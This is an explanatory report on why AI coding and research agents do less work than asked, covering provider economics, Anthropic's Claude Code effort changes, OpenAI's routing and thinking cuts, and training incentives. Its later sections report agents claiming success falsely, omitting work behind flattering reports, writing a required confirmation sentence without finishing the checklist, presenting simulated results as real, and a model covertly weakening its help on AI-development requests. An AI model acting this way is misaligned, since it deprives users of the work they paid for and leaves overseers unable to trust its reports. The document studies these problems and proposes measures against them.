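In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model a monopoly that sells both subscriptions and advertising. Quality in their model can mean a better language model, more reasoning or a higher usage limit. They find that when the provider offers plans both with and without advertising, the middle plans are of lower quality than they would be if it sold only subscriptions. This makes premium users less tempted to switch to a cheaper plan, so they pay more for the same service. But advertising also funds useful service for some people who would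 otherwise get none.

### Competition and repeat custom

A monopoly can gain from serving users worse more easily than a provider whose dissatisfied users can leave. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis et al., 2026) models several providers that charge for computing and compete for the same users. If users always choose the best value, the strongest provider wins them all. It then uses as much computing as it can while still offering better value than any rival could.

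In one example, a provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1. It charges 25% above cost, and users value each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. Users get a net value of $1.09 from the cheaper mode and $0.55 from the expensive one. The provider's only rival can offer them at most $0.38, so they will choose the provider in either mode. The provider therefore uses the expensive mode, which raises its profit from about $0.06 to $0.25, even though the extra accuracy is worth less to users than it costs to produce.

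In experiments with small open models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that the best possible outcome for users and providers together was worth up to 19% more than the outcome the market produced. Providers used too much computing because each extra token earned them more money. With a flat fee, by the same logic, the strongest provider would cut computing until its service was only slightly better than its best rival's. Competition would then guarantee users roughly the second-best service on offer, which could still be poor if every provider was short of computers.

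Repeat business gives a provider a reason to work hard even when users can't observe its effort. Suppose skipping the final checks on a task saves $0.50, and a customer who discovers this will leave, taking $20 of future profit. Skipping the checks pays only if the chance of discovery is below 2.5%. If competition halves the future profit, that threshold rises to 5%, so lower prices can weaken the incentive to be thorough. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a competitive market in which sellers make an effort because keeping a customer is valuable. In this model, competition lowers the price only to the minimum that keeps the effort worthwhile.

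### When users can't judge the work

All of these restraints depend on users noticing bad work. Suppose Mahmood's subscriber notices only half of the failures and accepts the rest as finished work. The provider's expected cost with the standard model falls from 0.33 to 0.15, because an unnoticed failure causes neither a retry nor a cancellation. With the reasoning model, it falls only from 0.56 to 0.53. The provider's saving from using the standard model rises from 0.22 to 0.37, and 54% of tasks end with a failure that the subscriber mistakes for a success, compared with 5% for the reasoning model. An agent that falsely reports success can therefore save its provider money even when the user would have been willing to try again.

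Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested several restraints on sellers in a laboratory experiment with 936 people. Sellers knew whether each customer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment, but customers didn't. A customer who needed the expensive treatment and got the cheap one paid but got no benefit. In some versions, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, choose between competing sellers, or both.

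| | Share undertreated when sellers could charge for either treatment | Share undertreated when they had to charge for the one they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reputation nor competition | 53% | 60% |
| Reputation | 56% | 38% |
| Competition | 73% | 53% |
| Both | 64% | 36% |

When sellers could charge for either treatment, neither reputation nor competition alone significantly reduced undertreatment. Together, they reduced it when customers could verify which treatment they had received. Making sellers liable for an adequate treatment had a much larger effect. It ruled out undertreatment and raised the market's efficiency, the share of possible gains that people achieved, from 18% to 84%.

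Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on experience goods, whose quality buyers discover after buying them. Reputation made those markets work better, and competition improved them further. An agent's work can be either kind of good. A user soon finds out whether a program starts, but may never learn whether the agent read every document before summarising them.

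The experiment is an imperfect guide to AI companies. Its customers could judge a seller only by their own dealings, whereas AI users can read reviews and benchmark results. But the customers always knew when a treatment had failed, and users of agents often don't. An incentive also doesn't determine what people do, since 27% of sellers with no restraints gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

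Business buyers are better off if they can run their own tests. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform where providers compete on price at guaranteed quality levels, so that none can win customers by offering cheaper but worse service.

Testing works best when a company has many similar tasks with clear right answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 60%, it would need about 30 graded tasks from before the fall and 30 from after it. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, it would need nearly 700 from each period. An individual subscriber rarely has that many comparable tasks, and even a large company may have no answer key for research or legal work. A provider could also perform well on the kinds of task that buyers test and put less effort into the rest.

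## How have product decisions lowered agents' effort in practice?

In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become careless and stopped too soon. Anthropic's internal tests had missed the problem. The company eventually blamed three changes to the product, one of which lowered the agent's default effort. One user's logs, replies from the head of Claude Code and a company postmortem are public, so outsiders can compare them.

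### The move to medium effort

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. It also introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think at each turn instead of giving it a fixed budget. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, dates the switch to adaptive thinking to 9 February in a Hacker News post.

On 4 March, Anthropic made medium effort the default in Claude Code, after some users found that the model thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. High effort also used up a lot of their tokens. According to Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort did slightly worse in the company's tests but was much faster on most tasks.

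A message in the program announced the change, and users could switch back to high. Anthropic later added a notice at startup and a control that showed the current level, but most users stayed on medium. The theory of defaults predicts this when changing a setting takes even a little trouble, but some users hadn't noticed the change. One programmer wrote in the discussion under bcherny's post that they learned of the new default only after the quality of the work collapsed, and that fixing the damage took about a day.

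*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that subscribers on the Pro plan couldn't change the effort level in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products.

In the week after 4 March, Claude Code also stopped showing users the model's thinking unless they changed a setting. Users therefore lost one way to check how much the agent was thinking just as Anthropic lowered the default effort level.

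### One programmer's logs

In early April, a complaint on GitHub described Claude Code as "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The PC Gamer article *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connected the complaint to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that post at the chipmaker. Ben Vanik, a programmer, said on Hacker News that he wrote the analysis in the complaint, which he also published as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April, apparently all from his own work.

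The best-known figure, the agent's number of file reads per edit, fell from 6.6 in the two weeks ending 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same period, the share of edits to files that the agent hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. An agent that edits a file without reading it may break the surrounding code or duplicate an existing function.

The early figures rest on much less work than the later ones. The 6.2% represents 72 edits, so the agent made about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with nearly 15,000 in the later one. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to running between five and ten or more across ten projects in early March. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, which the main agent starts for research or review. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then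 edited it, the analysis may have counted the edit as unresearched. The report doesn't explain how it treated such cases.

Vanik also wrote a stop hook that searched the agent's closing message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point". If the hook found one, it sent the agent back to work with a correction, but it let the agent stop on the next attempt. According to the report, the hook fired 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and had never fired before then.

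That contrast arose partly because Vanik added each phrase to the hook after an incident in which the agent had tried to stop or avoid work, so the list fits the later period better than the earlier one. The total is also approximate, because the report's daily counts add up to 176 and its categories to 149. In 73 of the 149 categorised cases, the agent had denied responsibility for a failure, for example by calling it an existing bug. The hook fired on such phrases even if the bug already existed. Only 62 cases involved the agent stopping, asking whether to go on, or suggesting a new session. Some of those were probably early stops, but nobody checked how much work remained.

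The third measure was the length of the model's thinking. Each block of thinking carries a signature, a string of characters that remains in the log when the text is hidden. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.97, so the report used signatures to estimate the length of hidden text. The estimated median length of thinking fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after Claude Code had hidden the thinking completely.

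Most of that fall happened while the text was still visible, so it doesn't depend on the estimate. But Cherny's reply indicates that the visible text was a summary. If so, the fall could reflect shorter summaries as well as less thinking, and the relationship between signature and text might have changed once Claude Code stopped needing the summaries.

Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the logs and wrote the report, which ends with a plea for Anthropic to restore the model's ability to think. The report attributes nearly every pattern to reduced thinking, and at least one of its conclusions doesn't follow from its data. It suggests that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy, because the ratio of signature lengths between the highest and lowest hours of the day rose from 2.6 before 8 March to 8.8 afterwards. But the two highest hours contained only 13 and 50 blocks of thinking,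 and without them the later ratio is also 2.6.

### Cherny's replies

Cherny wrote that the change hid the model's thinking from users without reducing it, and that the program responded faster because it no longer had to produce a summary. A model analysing saved logs might therefore count hidden thinking as missing.

Cherny attributed the fall in thinking by late February to adaptive thinking and the medium default. Anthropic didn't introduce the medium default until March, so of the two changes, only adaptive thinking came early enough to have caused the fall.

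Cherny advised users who wanted more thinking to choose high effort. Another programmer replied that the agent rushed to finish even at high effort, and Cherny asked for examples. A third user supplied some, and after reading five of that user's transcripts, Cherny confirmed that every request had asked for high effort. The agent had invented facts in some turns, including a version number for the payment company Stripe's API and a list of software packages. It had done no reasoning in those turns, but its answers were correct in turns with deep reasoning. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking had allocated too little reasoning, and he suggested turning it off while Anthropic investigated.

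A user could therefore ask for high effort and still get no reasoning when it mattered. How often this happened is unknown, because a dissatisfied user had chosen the transcripts. Turning adaptive thinking off didn't clearly solve the problem. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the transcripts still got poor results.

Vanik said he had already turned adaptive thinking off and set effort to the maximum. He accused Anthropic of secretly limiting subscribers to about a tenth of the earlier amount of thinking, although his own report's estimate was closer to a quarter. His report doesn't compare the same tasks run through a subscription and through the metered API, which would have tested the accusation.

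### What the postmortem explained

Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April. In its postmortem on 23 April, it called the earlier switch to medium effort "the wrong tradeoff" and described two other problems.

One cause was a bug in a change meant to save computation. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, where the model can see why it made each change. After an hour of inactivity, Anthropic no longer had the stored computation for that history, so it had to process the whole history again when the user resumed the session. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to shorten the history by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn of the session.

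The agent kept working, but it had less and less record of why it had done things, and it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also kept changing the history, so the stored computation no longer matched and the model had to process more text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits unexpectedly quickly. The change was meant to save tokens, but it increased their use until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

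The other problem was an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It was part of the system prompt, the standing text that the harness sends with each request, and it limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, it linked the instruction to a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

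Anthropic's staff and automated checks had missed these problems for several reasons. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Many employees were using a different version of Claude Code than customers were. The company also found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. It promised broader tests, slower rollouts and more use of the public version by its own staff.

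The postmortem doesn't explain most of what Vanik measured. The table compares his weekly file reads per edit with the dates of the changes.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Change to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort drops to medium |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Thinking is hidden in all of Vanik's sessions |
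| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug starts deleting earlier reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Reads per edit had already fallen by more than half before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The bug began the day after the last entry in the stop hook's log, and the word limit came two weeks after Vanik's data ended. The new default also wouldn't have affected him if he was using maximum effort throughout, though it isn't clear when he chose that setting. Adaptive thinking fits the dates best, but the postmortem doesn't list it as a cause. Growth in Vanik's workload could also explain some of the later decline.

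Other evidence is mixed. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). But the security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode was comparing models, so its tests might not have detected a problem in Claude Code itself.

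Some programmers on Hacker News reported the same decline when they used Claude through other companies' software. If they were right, the changes to Claude Code can't have been the only cause, and Anthropic's statement that its API was unaffected would be incomplete. But these reports are anecdotal, and other users noticed no decline.

### Speed, token use or cost

Anthropic said it lowered the default so that users would wait less and use fewer of the tokens counted against their limits. Many users suspected that the real reason was a shortage of computing capacity. Nolan reported that the company had suffered outages and tightened its usage limits at busy times. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure but denied degrading its models. An executive at OpenAI claimed that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing capacity, though OpenAI, as a competitor,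 had an obvious reason to say so.

The stated reasons for lowering effort are hard to separate from the suspected one, saving Anthropic money, because using fewer tokens per task often does that and also makes a subscriber's usage limit last longer. Cherny described medium effort as a good balance of intelligence against delay and cost, but he didn't say whether he meant the user's cost or Anthropic's.

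The changes affected products that many people use through flat-rate subscriptions, but not the metered API. We would expect this pattern if the provider were acting in its financial interest, but also if a team only wanted to make Claude Code faster.

Anthropic's later decisions suggest that saving computing power wasn't its overriding aim. It restored high effort after about a month, while it was still short of capacity, and set the default for Opus 4.7 higher still, at xhigh. It also reset every subscriber's usage limit on 23 April, which let people use more. But a company that had tried to save money and then started losing customers might have done the same. Some users said they had cancelled, and OpenAI was competing for them with Codex.

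The record shows that Anthropic knowingly chose a default setting that its own tests had found slightly worse. The company's denial concerns the models, not the default setting, so it leaves open whether the company's own computing costs influenced that choice. Only internal records of the decision would show whether they did.

Vanik's report argues that reduced thinking would have cost Anthropic more than it saved, because an agent has to redo the work it gets wrong. It estimates that his usage in March would have cost $42,121 at metered prices, while he paid $400 in subscription fees. That estimate is probably too high, since it is well over twice the value of the usage that SemiAnalysis calculated a subscriber could get for that fee. His requests to the model rose 80-fold from February to March, but he was also running far more agents, so it is unclear from the increase how much of the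 work was repeated.

### Routing in GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it changed the amount of thinking in ChatGPT with a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons first. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the choice depended on the question's type and complexity, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. Users who reached their usage limits got smaller versions of both models.

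GPT-5's router failed for part of the first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" and that OpenAI was also adjusting how the router chose between models (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that Altman also promised more access to reasoning and a clearer display of which model was answering.

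As with Claude Code, some users suspected a money-saving motive. The Decoder reported that they thought OpenAI was steering expensive requests to cheaper models, and that paying customers' reasoning quotas had dropped sharply at first. OpenAI later raised the quota to 3,000 messages a week.

Altman's figures, quoted by Willison (2025), suggest that many people got more reasoning than before. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the Plus plan rose from 7% to 24%. Before GPT-5, users had to choose a reasoning model themselves. A router can therefore raise effort for people who never change the settings, even if it sends some difficult questions to the wrong model.

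OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan on 11 December 2025. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they chose another. According to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025), OpenAI said it made the change to give users more control over the choice of model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost.

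The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people expect a faster answer to be a better one, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise. If free users went back to choosing reasoning as rarely as before GPT-5, at least six in seven of those who had been getting reasoned answers each day would have lost them.

Paying users on the Plus and Pro plans lost automatic switching later, on 14 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. ChatGPT can still change models for safety reasons. These users can select more thinking manually, and since August they have had a slider for it.

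### Shorter thinking time in ChatGPT

OpenAI also reduced how long its reasoning models thought when users did choose them. In September 2025, it gave Plus subscribers a choice between Standard and Extended thinking for GPT-5. TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5's thinking time for faster or smarter answers* reported that Standard replaced the longer Extended setting as the default.

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in two settings, Standard and the quicker Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe both changes as part of continuing experiments to balance speed and quality, but don't give the number of seconds or tokens removed or the effect on answer quality.

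The January update also shortened Extended thinking by mistake. OpenAI restored it on 4 February, so for 25 days people who had chosen more thinking got less than the setting had previously provided. The notes have no January entry about the reductions, which appear in the entry for 4 February, after OpenAI had corrected the mistake.

Both companies said they made the cuts because users wanted faster responses. That could be true, and the companies could still have welcomed the savings. Each also made an unintended change that affected people who hadn't asked for less thinking. The OpenAI changes were to chat answers, however, and there are no comparable logs to show how they affected longer work.

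OpenAI has since made a similar choice in an agent product. When it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026, it said in the release notes that some subscribers might see Terra at medium effort, instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort, among the default presets in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks. Terra was cheaper than Sol in the earlier GPT-5.6 family, so the new preset may combine a cheaper model with more thinking. It is unclear whether this makes the work better or worse.

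GitHub used to move Copilot users to a cheaper model when they ran out of premium requests. This switch was easier for users to understand because it followed a limit they could see.

### Complaints about GPT-4 and a hidden limit in 2026

Complaints about lazy models predate these cases. In late 2023, ChatGPT users said that GPT-4 had started leaving code unfinished and telling them to complete it. OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that any change was unintentional. In January 2024, it released a version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was meant to reduce this "laziness". One participant in the 2026 Hacker News discussion argued that people had made such complaints ever since without producing evidence from their saved conversations, and that their expectations had risen. Rising expectations may explain some complaints, but in the Claude Code case Anthropic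 confirmed that part of the decline was real.

Anthropic designed its new model, Claude Fable 5, to identify requests related to developing advanced language models and make its help less effective without telling the user, according to the model's documentation. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" in June 2026.

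Anthropic presented the limit as a safeguard, and there is no sign that it was meant to save computing power. But a user whose request triggered it would have received deliberately weaker work with no indication of this. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, noted that the company apologised and agreed to make the limit visible, but didn't remove it.

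## What in training teaches a model to stop early?

Anthropic could undo Claude Code's lower default effort by changing a setting, but a habit learned in training is harder to remove because it is present in every product that uses the model. Developers publish little about how they train their leading models, so most of the evidence comes from small research models, users' experience, and reasoning about which behaviour a given reward favours.

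### How training rewards an attempt

Companies train agents largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, usually several times, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Over many tasks, the model picks up whatever habits earned high scores, including habits about when to stop, without needing to know or think about the scoring rule. If attempts that convert 60 of 100 functions score as well as attempts that convert all 100, training doesn't favour converting the other 40.

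Training tends to make runs longer when the grader is reliable and the reward doesn't penalize length. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis that found this to be the default effect, although the paper also reports a contrary result of its own. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) trained a model to carry out visual searches in several steps, rewarding only correct answers. The model's runs grew longer and used up their budget more often. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain early stopping, but the way developers score attempts might.

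### Graders that judge how finished the work looks

Some work is hard to check, and the grader may have little evidence except the agent's report. Let *q* be the chance that the work is complete, and *m* the chance that the grader passes incomplete work. If the grader always passes complete work, and a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the expected score is *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*.

Suppose that another 40,000 tokens of work would raise *q*, the probability that the work is complete, from 0.7 to 0.9. With a perfect grader, the expected score rises by 0.2. With a grader that passes half of all incomplete work (*m* = 0.5), it rises only from 0.85 to 0.95. If the agent instead stops and writes a more persuasive report that raises *m* to 0.9, the expected score rises to 0.97, so training would favour the report over the extra work.

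A commenter on the Redwood Research essay described a toy version of this. They trained models on a word game in which each pair of words had to appear in a common phrase. The models learned to assure the grader that their phrases were very common, even when they weren't, and usually didn't mention this tactic in their reasoning.

A grader of this kind can also encourage too much output. Another commenter, who runs a company that uses AI to look for security flaws, complained that agents that found nothing wrong reported trivial problems. In that job, a long list of findings looks more successful than a short one.

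### Penalties on length

Developers can also penalize length, for example with the simple reward *R* = *S* − λ*T*, where *S* is the grader's score, *T* is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty rate. More work then raises the expected reward only if it raises the expected score by more than λ times the number of extra tokens. The table applies this to the 40,000 tokens in the example.

| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Penalty for continuing | Net gain with a perfect grader | Net gain if the grader passes half of incomplete work |
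|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.002 | 0.08 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| 0.004 | 0.16 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

Stopping early earns more reward once the penalty rate exceeds 0.005 with a perfect grader, or 0.0025 with the lenient one. A penalty that is harmless on tasks with good tests can therefore teach a model to stop early on tasks without them.

*Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* tested this reward with penalties of 0, 0.02 and 0.05 per unit of run length. If a correct answer scores 1 and each search step counts as one unit, five more steps increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points at a penalty of 0.02, or 25 at 0.05. Each increase in the penalty shortened the runs. Accuracy stayed about the same at 0.02 but fell at 0.05, so the lower penalty mostly removed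 wasted steps, while the higher one also removed useful steps.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains agents to judge code, reports a similar loss from a penalty applied throughout training. Median response length fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, median turns from 10 to 7, and the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%.

The paper's preferred method is more selective. It penalises an attempt only if the attempt scores at least 0.9, it is long compared with the other attempts at the task, and at least a quarter of the attempts share the top score. If four of eight attempts solve a task, an unusually long solution loses some reward. If only one of the eight solves it, that attempt keeps its full reward, however long it is. This protects persistence on hard tasks, but only if the grader is reliable. If the grader gives the top score to three incomplete attempts and to a much longer fourth that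 completes the task, the rule penalises the fourth.

*Long-MDR* (2026) does nearly the opposite for a research agent. It penalizes idling, hitting a cap and looping only in unsuccessful runs, so an agent on its way to a correct answer can finish early or continue. It penalizes repeated searches whether or not the run succeeds.

These experiments show that changing the reward can make an agent do less. They measured run length and success, but not whether the shortened runs ended in false claims of completion.

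The developers of Kimi K3, a widely used model, penalised overly long runs in training, according to *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026). The researchers suggest that this may be why Kimi summarises its history sooner than it needs to. In their tests, when Kimi wasn't told to wait, it first summarised after using a median of 29% of a 128,000-token budget. This saved tokens, but at budgets of that size or more, Kimi scored about 8 points lower than when the harness handled the summarising.

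### Runs cut off at the context limit

Training can also penalize long runs without an explicit penalty. If the training harness can't compact the context, an attempt that overfills the context window ends and may score zero. In the running example, an agent that stops has an expected score of 0.7 with a perfect grader. Continuing raises this to 0.9 if the agent finishes before it runs out of space, so stopping is better if the chance of running out is above 22%. With the lenient grader, stopping is better once that chance is above about 11%. A model trained this way could learn to stop as the window fills, and keep doing so in a product whose harness would have let it continue.

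Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that in the company's coding agent, Devin, the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it judged that it was near the end of its context window, even with plenty of room left. The model kept track of its remaining space, but its estimates, though very precise, were consistently too low. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety". One reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to prevent it, so the company added another at the end.

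Cognition then got better results by turning on a version with a 1-million-token window but capping the agent's use at 200,000 tokens. The agent had no more usable space than before, yet it stopped rushing. Cognition gives no figures for this, but the change suggests that the apparent limit caused the rushing, not the amount of text the model had to handle.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* confirms that Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks prematurely when it detected that it was nearing its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so Anthropic had to hand the work to another agent with an empty context window.

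The habit may not have gone away. Devoto and colleagues gave four models 90 questions about US government finances, with documents to search, and warned them when their context was nearly full. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarised their history and continued. Opus 5.5 also did worse at small budgets when it managed its own context than when the harness managed it. Hurrying made more sense here than in Cognition's case because the limit was real, but Opus 5.5 had the same tools for freeing up context as the other models.

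This comparison is also evidence that length penalties don't fully explain early stopping. Kimi K3, the model with a reported penalty, usually kept working. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what rewards it used to train Opus 5.5. To test the effect of truncation directly, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, one with compaction and one without, and compare when they stop in a harness that uses compaction.

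### Hard parts that nobody checks

A reward can favour skipping work even if the agent has unlimited tokens and space. In the async conversion, the program's old tests passed as long as the old code stayed in use. Suppose switching to the new code works 70% of the time and breaks the tests otherwise. If the grader runs only the old tests, skipping the switch earns 1 and attempting it earns 0.7 on average. If the grader also tests whether the program uses the new code, skipping the switch earns 0 and attempting it still earns 0.7, so the reward now favours attempting it.

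Rules against cheating could have a similar side effect. A developer might penalise agents for editing existing tests, because an agent can cheat by weakening them. But replacing old code sometimes requires new tests, and an agent that has learned to leave tests alone may leave the old code too. The Redwood Research essay suggests this as one possible reason the async conversion stayed unfinished even after the user told the agent to remove the old versions.

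### What Greenblatt saw in Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that essay in April 2026, found that Claude Opus 4.5 regularly left out parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then said it had finished. He once asked it to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to fail on "B is A". He told it to work thoroughly and on its own, but it skipped substantial parts without saying so. In its reports, it often gave long lists of completed work, sometimes with tick marks, and played down what was missing.

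Past a certain point in a run, the agent seemed to Greenblatt to be looking for a way to stop. It did as little as possible on further tasks, or asked for confirmation before each part. When a reviewing agent pointed out a gap, it replied that the missing part was future work, a known limitation, or impossible because of time constraints, though there were none. If he gave it a budget, it used that as a reason to finish early, so he thinks it probably helps to set budgets higher than he would otherwise want.

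The agent responded much better to people than to other agents. When Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, as it did after the async conversion. The question may have prompted the answer. Greenblatt mentions that the model sometimes took a request to look for issues as a hint that there was one, and once kept asking where the issue was when none existed. Asking the same question of agents that had finished would show how often they wrongly say they hadn't.

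Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context. Opus 4.6 had a context window of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000, and the problem tended to appear at around 500,000 to 700,000, well before the limit. Greenblatt found unfinished work much less common with Opus 4.6, but attributed most of the improvement to the larger window. He also saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, such as simulated results presented as real, though he had started giving it harder tasks.

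### What the countermeasures fixed and cost

Greenblatt first instructed the agent to be thorough and to resist its tendency to stop early, but it often ignored these instructions. He then added a checklist to complete before finishing, which helped a little, and required a review by a second agent, which helped more. The agent still skipped steps, so he used a stop hook that let it exit only after it wrote a set sentence confirming that it had completed the checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence even when it hadn't completed the checklist.

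He blocked the agent's shortcuts one at a time. The agent would fix a few problems and hurry through the rest of the list, so he made it start again from the top after each round of fixes. It documented faults instead of repairing them, so he repeatedly told it to repair them. He also removed any wording that implied the work was urgent. Outside the run, a planning agent divided the project into smaller tasks, checked each result and issued a new task for anything missing. Sometimes several agents did the same job in parallel and a reviewer chose the best version.

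By his estimate, measures of this kind, tailored to the problem, resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of a related one, but they also slowed and bloated the work. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. A lighter checklist with separate checks worked better. The reviewing agents were useful, but a worker's confident report sometimes persuaded them that the worker had achieved something it hadn't.

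### Apparent success as an explanation

Greenblatt speculates that these models seek apparent success. In his account, training on hard-to-grade tasks rewarded work that looked good, and the models learned a collection of habits that make work look good in general. This would explain why they skip parts that are both risky and hard to check, write flattering reports, and avoid testing a whole program when a narrow test is sure to pass. He doesn't think the models were pursuing a single, consistent goal.

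The hypothesis rests largely on the experience of one researcher, Greenblatt, who acknowledges that his use of the models is unusual. He gives them very difficult tasks, many of them hard to check, and often leaves groups of agents to run on their own for long periods. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person watching closely. Others told him that Codex was less sloppy and oversold its work less, but was also less competent on loosely specified work. He had no access to Anthropic's training rewards and ran no experiment that changed them.

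The longest reply came from a commenter who works at an AI company and sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned". They accepted the essay's description of the behaviour and said it had made them think the problem was more common and more important than they had believed. But they objected that the essay left out what many people had expected of models this capable a few years earlier, which was that they would pursue power, subvert their training or systematically hide mistakes. The commenter saw little sign of this in current models. They thought the unfinished work came from shallow habits and was therefore easier to detect and measure than deliberate deception would be.

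Greenblatt agreed with much of this, though he thought some OpenAI models had reasoned fairly competently about how to satisfy a grader. He added that people at AI companies tell him such faults usually have mundane causes in training. Boaz Barak of OpenAI also sided with the commenter. He had written in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that dishonesty and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) were not fully solved. He said the problem was real and developers were making progress on it, but more slowly than companies were deploying AI in high-stakes settings.

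Another reader thought the essay was too generous to the models, arguing that if an agent does whatever would have earned a reward in training, there is no need to describe its behaviour as a set of unconscious habits. The two descriptions predict different behaviour. An agent that models its grader should adapt when it learns how the grading works, for instance by doing only the parts that count, while an agent with fixed habits should keep making the same omissions.

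### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model can't do the rest of the work. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish giving up from inability using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A solution with *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 12 disks need at least 4,095. They gave six older models 270 puzzles whose solutions all fit within the models' output limits. They counted a failure as giving up if the model abandoned the puzzle and said it was too long or complex.

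| Model | Share of failures that were giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

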